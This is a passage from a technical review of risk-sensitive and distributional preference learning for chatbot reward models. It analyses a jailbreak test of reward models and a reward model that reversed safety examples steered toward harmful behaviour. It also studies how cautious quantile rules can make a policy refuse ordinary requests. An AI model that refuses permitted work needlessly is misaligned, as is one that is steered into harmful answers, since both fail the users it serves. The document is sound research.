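Silence is a poor baseline in the college example because silence causes the harm there. The same is true for medical warnings and requests from people in an emergency. A developer could choose the baseline by type of request, treating refusal as neutral for weapons and as potentially harmful for health. This would make the value judgement explicit and open to challenge, unlike letting the network's initial weights set the baseline.

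Zhao and colleagues give another reason to go beyond averages. They write that minimising average harmfulness can fail when a response harms only a minority of users. Expected utility protects a minority only if its members' losses outweigh everyone else's gains, and a developer may reasonably refuse to trade one person's serious injury for a small convenience to thousands.

### A veto for the most averse context

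Cautious rules can give very few people control over the policy. Suppose a plain answer about evolution is worth 2 to 99% of people and −3 to the other 1%, and a refusal is worth 0 to everyone. The answer's expected utility is 1.95, but its 1% quantile is −3, so a policy that maximizes that quantile refuses. It would refuse even if the answer were worth 2,000 to the majority, because the quantile would still be −3. Minimizing worst-case regret also leads to a refusal here, since the objectors lose 3 from the answer and the others lose only 2 from the refusal. However, this rule would favor the answer if it were worth more than 3 to the majority.

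The quantile level determines how small a group can block a response. A group making up 1% of the population can do so at the 1% level but not at the 5% level. A developer who picks 1% to catch rare dangers also lets any group of that size block responses because of a strong preference or a political aim. If such a group contributes labels, it can also exaggerate its preferences, for example by consistently marking down every answer on a subject.

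Vetoes from different small groups can also combine to exclude every substantive answer. If a different 1% of people objects to each one, only the refusal remains under the quantile rule, even though nearly everyone would prefer any of the answers to it. The refusal itself can't be vetoed, because its utility is fixed by assumption. A developer who uses refusal as the zero point should therefore check how often the trained policy refuses ordinary requests.

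### Three risk-sensitive methods

Researchers have built risk rules into training in several ways, but the risk in their experiments often comes from something other than hidden context.

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations*, address the shortage of data. Their method learns from comparisons between an agent's trajectories. For each trajectory, one network estimates a Beta distribution over its chance of beating an average one. The two parameters act like counts of votes for and against. With three votes for and two against, the mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.2. With 300 for and 200 against, the mean is the same but the standard deviation falls to 0.02. A second network uses these estimates to learn a distribution of rewards, and a third estimates the distribution of total reward for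 each action. The policy chooses actions by CVaR.

This method would therefore assign almost no uncertainty to a 60/40 split between two firmly opposed camps once enough people had voted. That is correct for the chance of winning, but it hides the disagreement. An earlier workshop version, *Uncertainty-aware Preference Alignment in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2024), attributed the uncertainty to people's diverse backgrounds. The 2025 paper attributes it to limited data and explicitly contrasts this with the hidden context that DPL addresses.

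To test the method, the researchers added random noise to regions of several simulated environments and generated preferences from the true rewards and the time spent in those regions. Trajectories through them were more varied, so each received fewer comparisons. The table gives results for two simulated robots, an ant and a swimmer. The middle column shows results for a policy that maximises the average of the same learned reward distribution.

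| | Standard preference learning | Learned distribution, neutral policy | Learned distribution, CVaR policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant: average reward | −1,815 | −1,768 | −1,896 |
| Ant: average reward, worst 10% of episodes | −3,092 | −2,635 | −2,215 |
| Ant: steps in the risky region | 58 | 53 | 22 |
| Swimmer: average reward | −2,822 | −2,575 | −2,913 |
| Swimmer: average reward, worst 10% of episodes | −4,513 | −4,070 | −3,498 |
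| Swimmer: steps in the risky region | 333 | 231 | 114 |

Replacing the neutral policy with the CVaR policy more than halves the time spent in risky regions, so much of the improvement comes from the risk rule. The CVaR policy also lowers average reward, and on the swimmer the cautious method had the lowest average of the seven methods compared. In three simulated mazes, the cautious method had the best worst-10% reward and spent the fewest steps in risky regions. But its results varied widely between runs. In one maze it averaged 86 steps in the risky region, with a standard deviation of 86 across four runs.

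Xu and colleagues also fine-tuned two language models, with 1.1 and 8 billion parameters, on human comparisons that put safety first. They compared their method with ordinary RLHF and with DPL on 280 prompts from 14 categories of harm, using OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge. They report that their method reduced harmful responses and that DPL also improved safety. They point out that DPL may have little to detect when the labels share one priority, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the methods would rank on data with mixed contexts.

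Zhao and colleagues mention harm to minorities as a motive, but their model has a single reward function for everyone. The risk comes from the environment, where the same policy can produce different trajectories by chance. Their algorithm, RA-PbRL, learns from comparisons of whole trajectories. It can apply a risk rule such as CVaR either once to the distribution of the final reward (static) or again at every step (nested).

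The static and nested rules can give very different scores. Suppose a task has two steps, each with a 10% chance of failure, and the reward is 0 if both fail and 1 otherwise. Both fail in 1% of cases, so the static 10% CVaR is 0.9. The nested score is 0, because the worst 10% of outcomes after an initial failure have a value of 0, and that initial failure is itself the worst 10% of the first step. For a single chatbot response, the two rules give the same score. In a long conversation, a nested rule would treat a user's hidden context as if it could change for the worse at each turn, although the user's values mostly stay the same.

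The main result for RA-PbRL is a proof that its average shortfall per episode, compared with the best cautious policy, tends to zero as the number of episodes grows. The proof assumes that the developer knows how differences in reward translate into choice probabilities and which features of a trajectory matter. With hidden context, the developer doesn't know how to translate a mixed population's choices back into utilities.

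*Contextual Preference Distribution Learning* (Hudson, Charlin and Frejinger, 2026) studies risk that comes from variation in human preferences. Its example is a ridesharing company that assigns drivers to passengers without knowing which routes the drivers will take. A model predicts a distribution of drivers' preferences from features of the road network, and training adjusts the model until simulated drivers use each road as often as real ones. The company then samples many possible sets of route choices and picks the assignment with the lowest CVaR, which here is the average travel cost in the worst 5% of cases.

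Hudson and colleagues measured surprise in a synthetic road network, defining it as the squared difference between an assignment's expected cost under the true preferences and under the predicted ones. Average surprise was 2.4 to 114 times lower than for a neutral method that knew the drivers' true average preferences, and 1.6 to 25 times lower than for the leading cautious alternatives. Surprise includes early arrivals as well as late ones, and they report that the alternatives rarely led to costs above those predicted, so the figures mostly reflect better forecasts rather than fewer bad outcomes.

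The ridesharing problem is also easier than learning from preference labels. The model has data on many choices on each network and the features that shape them, so part of the context is observed. More importantly, the company applies CVaR to travel cost, which has a natural zero and a common unit, rather than to the drivers' utilities. Labels on chatbot responses include no such measure of harm.

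## Evidence that inferred context makes a policy safer

The evidence that inferred context can make a chatbot safer comes mainly from one experiment. Siththaranjan and colleagues hid the labelling criterion in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, trained reward models based on Llama 2, and tested how often the models scored a harmful answer above a safe one. Their best DPL model, using the 1% quantile as its risk rule, made this error about half as often as a standard reward model.

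### The jailbreak experiment

A jailbreak is a prompt written to trick a chatbot into granting a request it would normally refuse. The test prompts came from a collection by Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, who had found that many jailbreaks work by making a chatbot's helpfulness training conflict with its harmlessness training. The collection included responses from OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Siththaranjan's team kept the prompts that had worked on only one of the two, which gave 187 pairs of one safe and one harmful response.

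The jailbreak rate is the percentage of these pairs in which a reward model scores the harmful response higher. Helpfulness accuracy is the percentage of held-out helpfulness comparisons in which the reward model assigns the higher score to the response the annotator chose.

| Training data | Reward model | Score | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | Standard | Single score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
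| Harmlessness only | Standard | Single score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | Standard | Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both | Mean-and-variance DPL | Mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Both | Mean-and-variance DPL | 1% quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Both | Categorical DPL | Mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both | Categorical DPL | 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

A model trained on harmlessness alone almost never prefers the harmful response, but it judges helpfulness no better than chance. On the combined data, the standard model prefers the harmful response in 47 of the 187 pairs, and categorical DPL with the risk rule does so in 25. When the two DPL models maximise the mean instead of applying the risk rule, they do worse than standard training, with 57 and 60 pairs. Switching to DPL therefore helps on this test only if the developer also uses the estimated spread.

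Every model scored the same pairs, so the uncertainty depends on how many pairs changed sides, which cannot be worked out from the totals. The fall from 47 to 25 is at least about 2.6 standard errors. The mean-and-variance model's fall from 47 to 38 could be between 1 and 3 standard errors, as could the rise from 47 to 57 without the risk rule. These figures treat the pairs as independent, so they are too high if several prompts use the same trick. The researchers also report only one result per model, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

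In one example, a user asks for help with a minor crime. The standard model scored the harmful answer above the refusal. DPL also gave the harmful answer a higher mean score, but its distribution was wide enough that its 1% quantile fell below the refusal's.

DPL also registered the mixed criteria across the dataset as a whole. The share of variation that it attributed to the text of the response, $r^2$, was lowest for the combined data:

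| Training data | $r^2$, mean-and-variance | $r^2$, categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions give the same order, which is some evidence that $r^2$ can indicate a hidden criterion. The comparison is slightly uneven because the single-criterion models were trained for two passes over their data and the combined models for one. A second pass lets a network memorise some labels, which would narrow its spreads and raise $r^2$.

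### Half the labels came from a machine

In Anthropic's original data, the prompts usually indicate the labelling criterion, because most dangerous requests carry harmlessness labels and most ordinary ones carry helpfulness labels. To hide the criterion, Siththaranjan and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the comparisons by the opposite criterion.

When GPT-3.5 used the same criterion as the original annotators, it agreed with them 63% of the time, about as often as Anthropic's researchers had agreed with their crowdworkers. If GPT-3.5 and the annotators made errors independently and equally often, each would have been right about three-quarters of the time. The labels were therefore noisy, though perhaps no noisier than usual.

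A more awkward consequence is that the criterion was confounded with the labeller. On dangerous requests, the harmlessness labels came mostly from people and the helpfulness labels mostly from GPT-3.5. On ordinary requests it was the other way round. Some of the spread that DPL found may therefore come from differences between people and GPT-3.5 rather than between criteria. Having GPT-3.5 relabel half the data by the *same* criterion would be a control, because any spread that then appeared could not come from mixing criteria.

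The relabelling also made the experiment easier than the real problem. About half the labels were based on harmlessness, so DPL did not have to detect a rare objection. A developer worried about people with eating disorders, for example, needs the method to work when the relevant context accounts for one label in a hundred, and the experiment did not test that case.

### Why did the refusals get less spread?

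The two criteria disagree about refusals of dangerous requests as much as they do about harmful answers, since each criterion ranks first the response that the other ranks last. If the mean-and-variance model had given both responses the same spread, the 1% quantile would have ranked them in the same order as the mean and prevented no jailbreaks. The risk rule's success therefore depends on the model giving the two responses different spreads, and the conflict between the criteria does not explain that difference.

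One possible source is how people judge refusals of ordinary requests. A needless refusal is unhelpful, and it may also lose on harmlessness, because the instructions to GPT-3.5, which followed Anthropic's instructions to crowdworkers, listed "inappropriate and unhelpful" responses as examples of harm. A network trained on comparisons that refusals lose under both criteria could learn to predict a low mean and a narrow spread for refusals, and do the same when the request is dangerous. That would fit the example above, in which the refusal had the lower mean and the narrower spread.

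The mix of candidate responses could have the same effect, because DPL tends to assign more spread to whichever kind of response is less common. If most candidate responses to dangerous requests were safe, the harmful ones would look contested. A dataset generated by a more compliant chatbot could then make the refusals look risky instead. Retraining without some of the refusals would test this explanation.

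The spread might also reflect style. Harmful answers are often long and detailed, whereas refusals tend to be short and formulaic. Each test pair contains one answer from ChatGPT and one from Claude, so a reward model could sometimes tell them apart by each model's usual style. The risk rule barely changed helpfulness accuracy, so it can't have penalised all long answers heavily, but it could still have penalised the unusual formats that jailbreak prompts ask for. Testing short harmful answers and long harmless ones in the same formats would show whether the spread reflects harm.

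### Disagreement in ordinary preference data

Siththaranjan's team created their hidden context on purpose. Zhang and colleagues studied disagreements that arose naturally in MultiPref (about 10,000 pairs, four annotators each) and HelpSteer2 (about 12,000 pairs, three to five annotators each). The table shows the causes they assigned to samples of the diverging pairs. A pair can have several causes, so the columns do not add up to 100%.

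| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Factual errors and garbled output | 14% | 24% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Two refusals compared | 20% | 0% |
| A refusal compared with compliance | 5% | 4% |
| What the chatbot is able to do | 4% | 4% |

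A spread learned from such data would mostly reflect disagreements about length, layout and interpretation. A policy that maximised a lower quantile might then avoid long answers and bulleted lists without becoming much safer. MultiPref also suggests that annotators can disagree as much about refusals as about the answers they replace. In a fifth of its sampled disagreements, annotators were comparing two refusals, which might differ in how they treated the assumption behind a loaded question. DPL trained on data like this could give refusals wide spreads too, and the difference in spread between refusals and other answers that helped in the jailbreak experiment might disappear.

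Zhang and colleagues also tested whether reward models could identify contested pairs. A standard regression model trained on combined 1-to-5 HelpSteer2 ratings scored the two responses nearly as far apart when annotators disagreed on a winner (1.22 points) as when they agreed (1.57 points). The gap was 0.86 points when most annotators saw a tie.

The next table compares the two mean-and-variance models from earlier with a Bradley-Terry model and a rating classifier. All four are based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The detection score again measures how well a model separates contested pairs from the rest, and guessing scores 0.5.

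| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref detection | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.44 | 67.8% | 0.49 |
| DPL-style mean-and-variance | 53.3% | 0.55 | 57.4% | 0.57 |
| Their mean-and-variance model | 66.4% | 0.62 | 68.4% | 0.58 |
| Their rating classifier | – | – | 65.9% | 0.65 |

The DPL-style model detects disagreement better than Bradley-Terry but is much worse at predicting preferences. The better models, a mean-and-variance model and a classifier, learn from richer data. The mean-and-variance model is trained to match all the annotators' answers to a pair, including ties and the difference between slight and strong preferences. During training, it also drops DPL's assumption that the two responses' utilities are independent, and uses the share of annotators who called a tie to estimate how closely the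 utilities are correlated. The classifier learns from every annotator's ratings of each response.

Even the detection scores rely on extra information. The researchers combined means and spreads into a measure of disagreement, using 500 examples to tune how much weight to give the spread. A developer with anonymous binary labels has no examples of known disagreement to tune on. The study therefore supports distributional reward models for developers who have several labels per pair, but only weakly supports inferring disagreement from single labels.

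### Later models and trained policies

A limited search of preprints found no repeat of the jailbreak test on models released in 2025 or 2026. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) has the closest recent comparison, with DPL as a baseline on two Llama models from 2024. Its data came from four types of simulated user, who valued helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness or following instructions. DPL correctly predicted 57.0% of preferences with the 3-billion-parameter model and 57.7% with the 8-billion-parameter one, compared with 57.1% and 57.4% for Bradley-Terry. This agrees with the original finding that DPL's means are about as accurate as ordinary scores. But the paper did not apply a risk rule or test safety, so it leaves the central claim untested.

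The original study also tested only reward models, so it did not test whether a policy would exploit errors in the estimated spreads. Helpfulness accuracy is measured on pairs of given responses, so it cannot show whether a trained policy would start refusing ordinary requests.

Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, did train a policy with a risk rule. His reward model predicts a distribution for each of 19 attributes, such as helpfulness and safety, and combines them into one distribution. The policy then maximises

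$$\mathbb{E}\big[-e^{-\lambda r}\big],$$

where $r$ is a reward drawn from the combined distribution and a larger $\lambda$ gives more weight to low rewards. With $\lambda=1$, a response with a certain reward of 0.5 scores −0.61, and one with an even chance of 0 or 1 scores −0.68. Dorka trained two versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on Anthropic's prompts, one with this rule and one with the average reward. The cautious policy ended with higher values for the 5% to 25% quantiles and a similar average.

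This is encouraging, but the policies were trained and evaluated with the same reward model. A policy that had learned to exploit errors in the quantiles would score just as well. The distributions also came from datasets that record a score for each attribute, which anonymous binary labels don't provide.

Dorka's method of combining attributes can also hide conflicts between them. Each quantile of the final distribution is a weighted average of the same quantile for every attribute. Suppose all the helpfulness quantiles of a response are 1 and all its harmlessness quantiles are 0. With equal weights, every combined quantile is 0.5, so the final distribution has no spread even though the response scores very differently on the two attributes.

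*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) reports a stronger safety result from a different kind of data. Its method trains a policy while constraining the whole distribution of harm scores, whereas earlier methods constrained the average. The policy's responses were less harmful than those of the baselines, including on unfamiliar types of test, and about as helpful as those from an earlier method. The risk rule acts on an explicit harm score, so the developer does not have to guess from the spread of preferences whether a response is dangerous. The result supports using risk rules when harm is measured separately.

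Inferring context can make a system less safe. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes a reward model that infers what a user wants from a few example comparisons. By giving the model safety examples with reversed labels, the researchers could steer it to prefer harmful behaviour. The model had inferred the context correctly, but it was a context that a developer should not serve. A cautious rule over all contexts gives some protection against this, because a high score in one context does not offset a low score in another. A policy that adapts to each inferred context has no such protection unless the developer adds a separate limit on harm.

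### A hide-and-recover test

A developer can test an inference method on data where the context was recorded by hiding that record, inferring the context from the remaining data, and comparing the resulting policy with one trained on the full record. The criterion behind each label is a good context to test first because it bears directly on safety.

The developer must first make sure the context is hidden. If a simple classifier can predict the criterion from the prompt, the reward model can too, and the test will be too easy. Ideally, people would label the same pairs under both criteria. If a machine supplies some of the labels, it should supply the same share under each criterion and for each kind of prompt, to avoid the entanglement in the original experiment.

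The comparison needs at least four policies, all trained from the same starting model with the same penalty for moving away from it:

- one trained on a standard reward model with the criterion hidden;
- one trained on inferred spreads or contexts with the risk rule;
- one trained on a standard reward model plus a fixed bonus for refusing;
- one trained on a reward model that sees the criterion, with the same risk rule.

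The third policy is included as a control because any method that makes refusals more attractive will reduce harmful answers, even if it has inferred no context. For the fourth policy, the reward model scores each response under each criterion. The developer measures these scores relative to a refusal, so that they share a zero point, and then applies the risk rule to them.

Training neutral versions of the second and fourth policies would also be useful. Hudson and colleagues similarly included two planners in their ridesharing experiment that knew the drivers' true preference distributions, one neutral and one cautious. Comparing such a pair shows how much caution helps when the inference is perfect.

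**Recovery.** The developer can check DPL against the reward model that sees the criterion. With two equally common criteria, the true spread of a response's utility relative to a refusal is half the difference between its scores under the two criteria. DPL's spreads should rank the responses to each prompt in the same order as the true spreads. If the method outputs types instead, the developer can check how well they match the recorded types.

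Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well a model recovers hidden context or finds rare annotator types. *CoPL* (2025) splits test pairs by whether two simulated groups of users agree about them. A single reward model shared by all users was right on 74.5% of the agreed pairs and 49.9% of the disputed ones. An overall average would not show that the model did no better than chance on the disputed pairs.

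A method can also appear to represent users without learning anything useful about them. Kim and Kim examined the variational method of Poddar and colleagues, which summarises each user as a vector. On the data with four user types, the vectors carried no information, and accuracy was the same as for Bradley-Terry. With two types, up to 88% of the vector's dimensions varied between users in the smaller Llama model, but accuracy was 62.4%, against 62.3% for Bradley-Terry. Kim and Kim's own method creates an artificial opposite of each user by reversing all of that user's labels, and trains the two vectors to mirror each other. It raised accuracy on the four-type data from 57.0% to 61.6%.

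*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) offers a more direct check for simulated users whose true preferences are known. It counts how often the preferences inferred for a user are closer to that user's true preferences than to any other user's. For real users, it compares accuracy using a person's own inferred preferences with accuracy using another randomly chosen person's. If the two are equal, the method has not learned anything specific to the individual.

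**Safety and excess refusals.** Each policy should answer new dangerous requests, including jailbreaks, and new ordinary ones, including harmless questions that mention dangerous subjects. The developer counts harmful answers to the first group and refusals of the second. These invented results show why both counts are necessary:

| Policy | Harmful answers to dangerous requests | Refusals of ordinary requests |
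|---|---|---|
| Standard, criterion hidden | 25% | 3% |
| Inferred spread with risk rule | 13% | 12% |
| Standard with refusal bonus | 13% | 10% |
| Criterion visible, with risk rule | 6% | 4% |

Training with the inferred spread closes 12 points of the 19-point gap between the standard policy and the one trained with the criterion visible. But the refusal bonus prevents just as many harmful answers with fewer needless refusals, so the inference has added nothing. If the policy trained with the inferred spread had refused only 5% of ordinary requests, the same safety gain would be good evidence that it had recovered something about the criterion. Because any method can prevent more harm by refusing more often, the developer should vary the level of caution and compare policies at equal refusal rates.

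A language model that picks the better of two answers is a poor substitute for these counts. Zhang and colleagues tested such a judge on pairs where human annotators had disagreed about whether the model should comply or refuse. The judge chose the compliant response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. It also favoured refusals that suggested a solution over those that simply said the model could not help. Such a judge would therefore tend to penalise a cautious policy even where many people would approve of the caution, and to reward rewording refusals in ways that do not affect safety.

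Developers should repeat the test with different random seeds and different mixtures of criteria. Reducing harmlessness labels from half the data to 10% and then 1% would show at what point the method stops detecting them. Developers could also build the method using one recorded context, then freeze every setting and test it on another, such as the annotator's identity. This would be useful because the context that matters after deployment will be one that nobody recorded, and a method tuned until it recovers the labelling criterion may have learned only how that criterion appears in Anthropic's data.

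## When a little more information is worth collecting

When two models fit the labels equally well but rank a pair of responses in opposite orders, further computation on the same labels can't show which is right. If the ranking matters, as it does for answers to dangerous requests, the developer needs a different kind of data. The options below are ordered roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

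| Addition | New labelling | What it helps settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link stored labels by the same person | None | How much people differ in strength of preference | Which side feels more strongly |
| Ask some people the same question twice | One extra answer each | Whether disagreement is stable or inconsistent | Whether inconsistent people have any preference |
| Allow "no preference" | New answers on a changed form | How many people have no preference | Whether they find both responses good or both bad |
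| Ask the same question several times | Often 3 to 12 answers each | Which response has the higher average utility | How bad either response is |
| Get a label from every annotator type | One answer per type for every pair | The size of the average utility gap | The types themselves, which must be known already |

### Linking labels that are already stored

If the dataset shows which labels came from the same person, the developer can use a method that Shirali and colleagues propose to estimate the variance term that standard DPO leaves out. An anonymous code that links two labels from the same person is enough.

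The method trains a joint model on pairs of labels by the same person, which may concern different prompts. The model predicts the probability that this person prefers the first response in both comparisons. To estimate the variance for responses $a$ and $b$, the developer gives the model the same comparison twice. Let $J_1$ be the predicted chance that a person chooses $a$ both times, and $J_2$ the chance that they choose $a$ and then $b$. The variance of the utility difference across annotators is then approximately

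$$V(a,b)=\frac{J_1-(J_1+J_2)^2}{\sigma'(\bar\Delta)^2}.$$

Since $J_1+J_2$ is the overall chance of choosing $a$, the numerator is the variance of that chance across annotators. Dividing by the squared slope of the logistic curve converts that variance into a variance of utilities.

Suppose half the annotators value $a$ 2 more than $b$, and the other half value them equally. The first half choose $a$ 88% of the time and the second half 50%, so $a$ wins 69% of labels. Standard DPO infers a utility gap of 0.80, although the average gap is 1. If each annotator labels the pair twice, they choose $a$ both times in 51.3% of cases, compared with 47.7% if everyone had the same 69% chance of choosing $a$. From this excess, the formula estimates the variance of the utility gap at about 0.94, close to the true value of 1.

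Corrected DPO predicts the share of labels favouring $a$ as $\sigma(h)+\tfrac{c}{2}\sigma''(h)V$, where $h$ is the gap implied by the policy and $c$ is the strength of the correction. With $c=1$, the inferred gap in this example is 1.01. Disagreement about strength of preference pulls vote shares towards 50%, and the correction widens the inferred gap to compensate.

A second label per person cannot help with every pair. In the earlier example, where 20% of annotators choose $b$ 98% of the time and the rest choose it 38% of the time, the labels split evenly although $b$ is worth 0.39 more on average. If we swap the responses, $a$ is worth 0.39 more, but the chance that a person chooses $b$ twice is 30.8% in both populations. Two labels per person show how much people differ, but not which side feels more strongly. A third label would help, because 23.2% of people in the original population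 would choose $b$ three times in a row, against 19.1% in the swapped one.

Shirali and colleagues tested corrected DPO in a small artificial setting with 40 prompts and 40 responses arranged in a circle. Three equally common types wanted a response 10 places before the prompt's position, at it, or 10 places after it. Average utility was highest near the two outer positions, but standard DPO favoured the middle. Corrected DPO favoured the outer positions at $c=1$, the value given by the theory, and came closer to the best policy as $c$ increased. A developer who doesn't know the true utilities would have no obvious way to choose a larger $c$. The test also gives little evidence of how well a joint model would work on real text, where it would have to generalise from pairs of different questions to the same question asked twice.

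The variance estimate may be more useful to a cautious developer than the corrected policy. If $b$ is a refusal, $V(a,b)$ estimates how much people differ over the value of answering instead of refusing. The developer can subtract a multiple of $\sqrt{V(a,b)}$ from the average utility gap between $a$ and $b$ to get a cautious score on which refusing counts as zero. Unlike DPL, this estimate does not assume that the two responses' utilities are independent.

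### Asking the same question twice

Repeated questions measure stable disagreement directly, without a joint model. Code a choice of $a$ as +1 and a choice of $b$ as −1. The product of two labels is 1 if they agree and −1 if they differ, so

$$P(Y\neq Y')=\frac{1-\mathbb{E}[YY']}{2}.$$

Let $m(z)$ be the average answer of a person of type $z$, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\tau$ across people. Two different people answer independently, so the expected product of their labels is $\mu^2$. When one person answers twice, both answers have mean $m(z)$. If the answers are independent once we know who the person is, their expected product is $\mathbb{E}[m(z)^2]=\mu^2+\tau$. Therefore

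$$D_{\text{diff}}=\frac{1-\mu^2}{2},\qquad D_{\text{same}}=\frac{1-\mu^2-\tau}{2},\qquad D_{\text{diff}}-D_{\text{same}}=\frac{\tau}{2}.$$

$D_{\text{diff}}$ is the rate at which people disagree with each other, and $D_{\text{same}}$ is the rate at which they contradict themselves. Saravanan and colleagues prove this identity without assuming the Bradley-Terry model or any other formula for how people choose.

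In the college example, 20% of labels favour mentioning the Pell Grant, so two random students disagree 32% of the time. If students contradict themselves 2% of the time, $\tau$ is 0.60, near its maximum of 0.64, and the students who want the information are a stable group. If they contradict themselves 30% of the time, $\tau$ is only 0.04, and most of the dissenters are people who might answer differently if asked again.

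A rate of 20% is harder to interpret. It would occur if 60% of students firmly preferred leaving out the grant and the other 40% answered at random. But repeats can't show whether that 40% waver between real preferences or have no preference.

### Allowing "no preference"

With a "no preference" button, the developer can measure the non-binary mass $\alpha$ directly as the share of people who press it, and $\mu$ as the share choosing $a$ minus the share choosing $b$. The developer no longer has to assume that people without a preference split evenly when forced to choose. In the earlier example where the longer response won 58% of labels, the button would show that 30% of people prefer each response and 40% prefer neither.

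The button can't show whether people who do choose would choose the same way again. A developer can learn this as well by asking some people twice with the button in place. If "no preference" counts as 0, the average product of a person's two answers is still $\mu^2+\tau$, so the same answers give all three quantities.

$\alpha$ combines ties with refusals to choose, so separate buttons for "equally good" and "both unacceptable" would make the answers easier to use. The "both unacceptable" button is especially valuable for safety, because an ordinary comparison doesn't show whether the preferred response was acceptable.

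### How many answers are enough

Saravanan and colleagues also give sample sizes for a simple decision rule. If $\alpha$ is above a chosen threshold, the system asks for more information or abstains. Otherwise, if $\tau$ is above its own threshold, it serves the camps differently. If both are low, it averages out the noise. Let $\Gamma$ be the smallest distance between a true value and its threshold, $Q$ the number of questions and $\delta$ the accepted chance of any wrong decision. The rule is reliable if each question has at least

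$$n_R=\frac{32}{\Gamma^2}\ln\frac{6Q}{\delta},\qquad n_B=\frac{128}{\Gamma^2}\ln\frac{6Q}{\delta},\qquad n_A=\frac{2}{\Gamma^2}\ln\frac{6Q}{\delta}$$

repeat pairs, ordinary binary labels and labels with a "no preference" option, respectively. With 95% confidence, these formulas give:

| Case | Repeat pairs | Binary labels | Labels with "no preference" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question, margin 0.1 | 15,300 | 61,300 | 960 |
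| One question, margin 0.2 | 3,800 | 15,300 | 240 |
| Each of 1,000 questions, margin 0.1 | 37,400 | 149,700 | 2,300 |

Measuring $\alpha$ needs far fewer answers because people report it directly, whereas $\tau$ is the difference between two estimated quantities.

These numbers are sufficient but very conservative. If $\mu$ is already well known, a normal approximation suggests that about 400 repeat pairs would be enough to estimate $\tau$ to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. About 100 answers would do the same for $\alpha$. In their simulations, Saravanan and colleagues supplemented the 512 binary labels with at most 64 repeat pairs and 64 labels that allowed abstention. This was enough, although every case was at least 0.13 from a threshold.

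Preference datasets usually have one label per prompt, so even 400 pairs per question is far too many, and developers must pool across questions. One simple design collects three labels per question, two from one person and one from another. Across all the questions, the developer counts how often the two people's first answers differ and subtracts how often the first person's two answers differ. The difference estimates half the average $\tau$. About 770 questions, each with different annotators, would give the average to within 0.1. This design also avoids the bias that comes from estimating $\tau$ by squaring the observed $\mu$ for each question. With only ten binary labels on an evenly split question, that bias makes the estimate too low by 0.1 on average.

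An average $\tau$ of 0.1 across pooled questions could mean mild disagreement on all of them or complete polarisation on one in ten. Developers should therefore pool within narrow groups, such as requests about medication, before combining the groups.

A low $\tau$ can also hide a rare danger. If 1% of people always reject a response that everyone else always prefers, $\tau$ is only 0.04. A rule with a threshold of 0.15 would treat their objection as noise, however serious it was. A sample of 400 people would include about four of them. Repeated labels would still help identify them for interviews, because people who make the same unusual choice twice are easier to pick out than people who dissent once.

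### Ranking by average utility with a few repeats

Stable disagreement doesn't determine which response has the higher average utility, because that also depends on how strongly people prefer one response to the other. In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) ask how many repeated comparisons are enough to identify the option with the higher average utility. They study rankings of language models, but the same mathematics applies to responses. Each context is a particular user with a particular task, and the user compares the same two options $d$ times. Choices follow a Bradley-Terry model with a known amount of randomness.

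A naive method estimates the utility gap in each context, restricts each estimate to the range considered possible, and averages the results. The restriction creates a bias because, if a user's true gap is at the top of the range, random error can lower the estimate but not raise it. The bias shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of repeats, so if the average utilities differ by $\Delta$, the method can need a number of repeats proportional to $1/\Delta^2$.

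A different score reduces the number of repeats to the order of $\ln(1/\Delta)$. If an option wins $W$ of the $d$ comparisons, its score is

$$H_W-H_{d-W},\qquad H_k=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1k,\quad H_0=0.$$

(The full formula divides by the Bradley-Terry scale, set to 1 here.) An option that wins three times out of four scores $1.83-1=0.83$. One that wins all four scores 2.08, whereas the ordinary log-odds would be infinite. If the true chance of winning is $p$, the expected score is the first $d$ terms of the series

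$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{p^k-(1-p)^k}{k}.$$

The left side is the utility gap, and the missing terms shrink exponentially as $d$ grows.

In the 98%/38% example, $b$ has an average score of exactly 0 with one or two answers per person. The score rises to 0.014 with three answers and 0.15 with ten, compared with a true average gap of 0.39. Three answers per person are therefore enough to get the order right, given enough people, although they badly underestimate the gap.

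Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can improve on the logarithmic growth in general. With $d$ answers per person, the data determine only the averages of $p, p^2,\dots,p^d$ across the population. Two populations can match on all of these averages and still have average utility gaps of opposite sign. The largest gap that can be hidden this way shrinks exponentially with $d$.

The table compares the methods on an artificial population with two strongly opposed sets of preferences. It gives the smallest number of repeats, from a preset list, at which each method would rank five models correctly if it had unlimited contexts. The last column is for a method that randomly varies how many answers it uses.

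| Smallest gap in average utility | Naive method | Harmonic score | Randomised method, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 0.015 | 512 | 4 | 1.8 |
| 0.005 | 4,096 | 8 | 2.1 |
| 0.002 | 24,576 | 12 | 2.2 |
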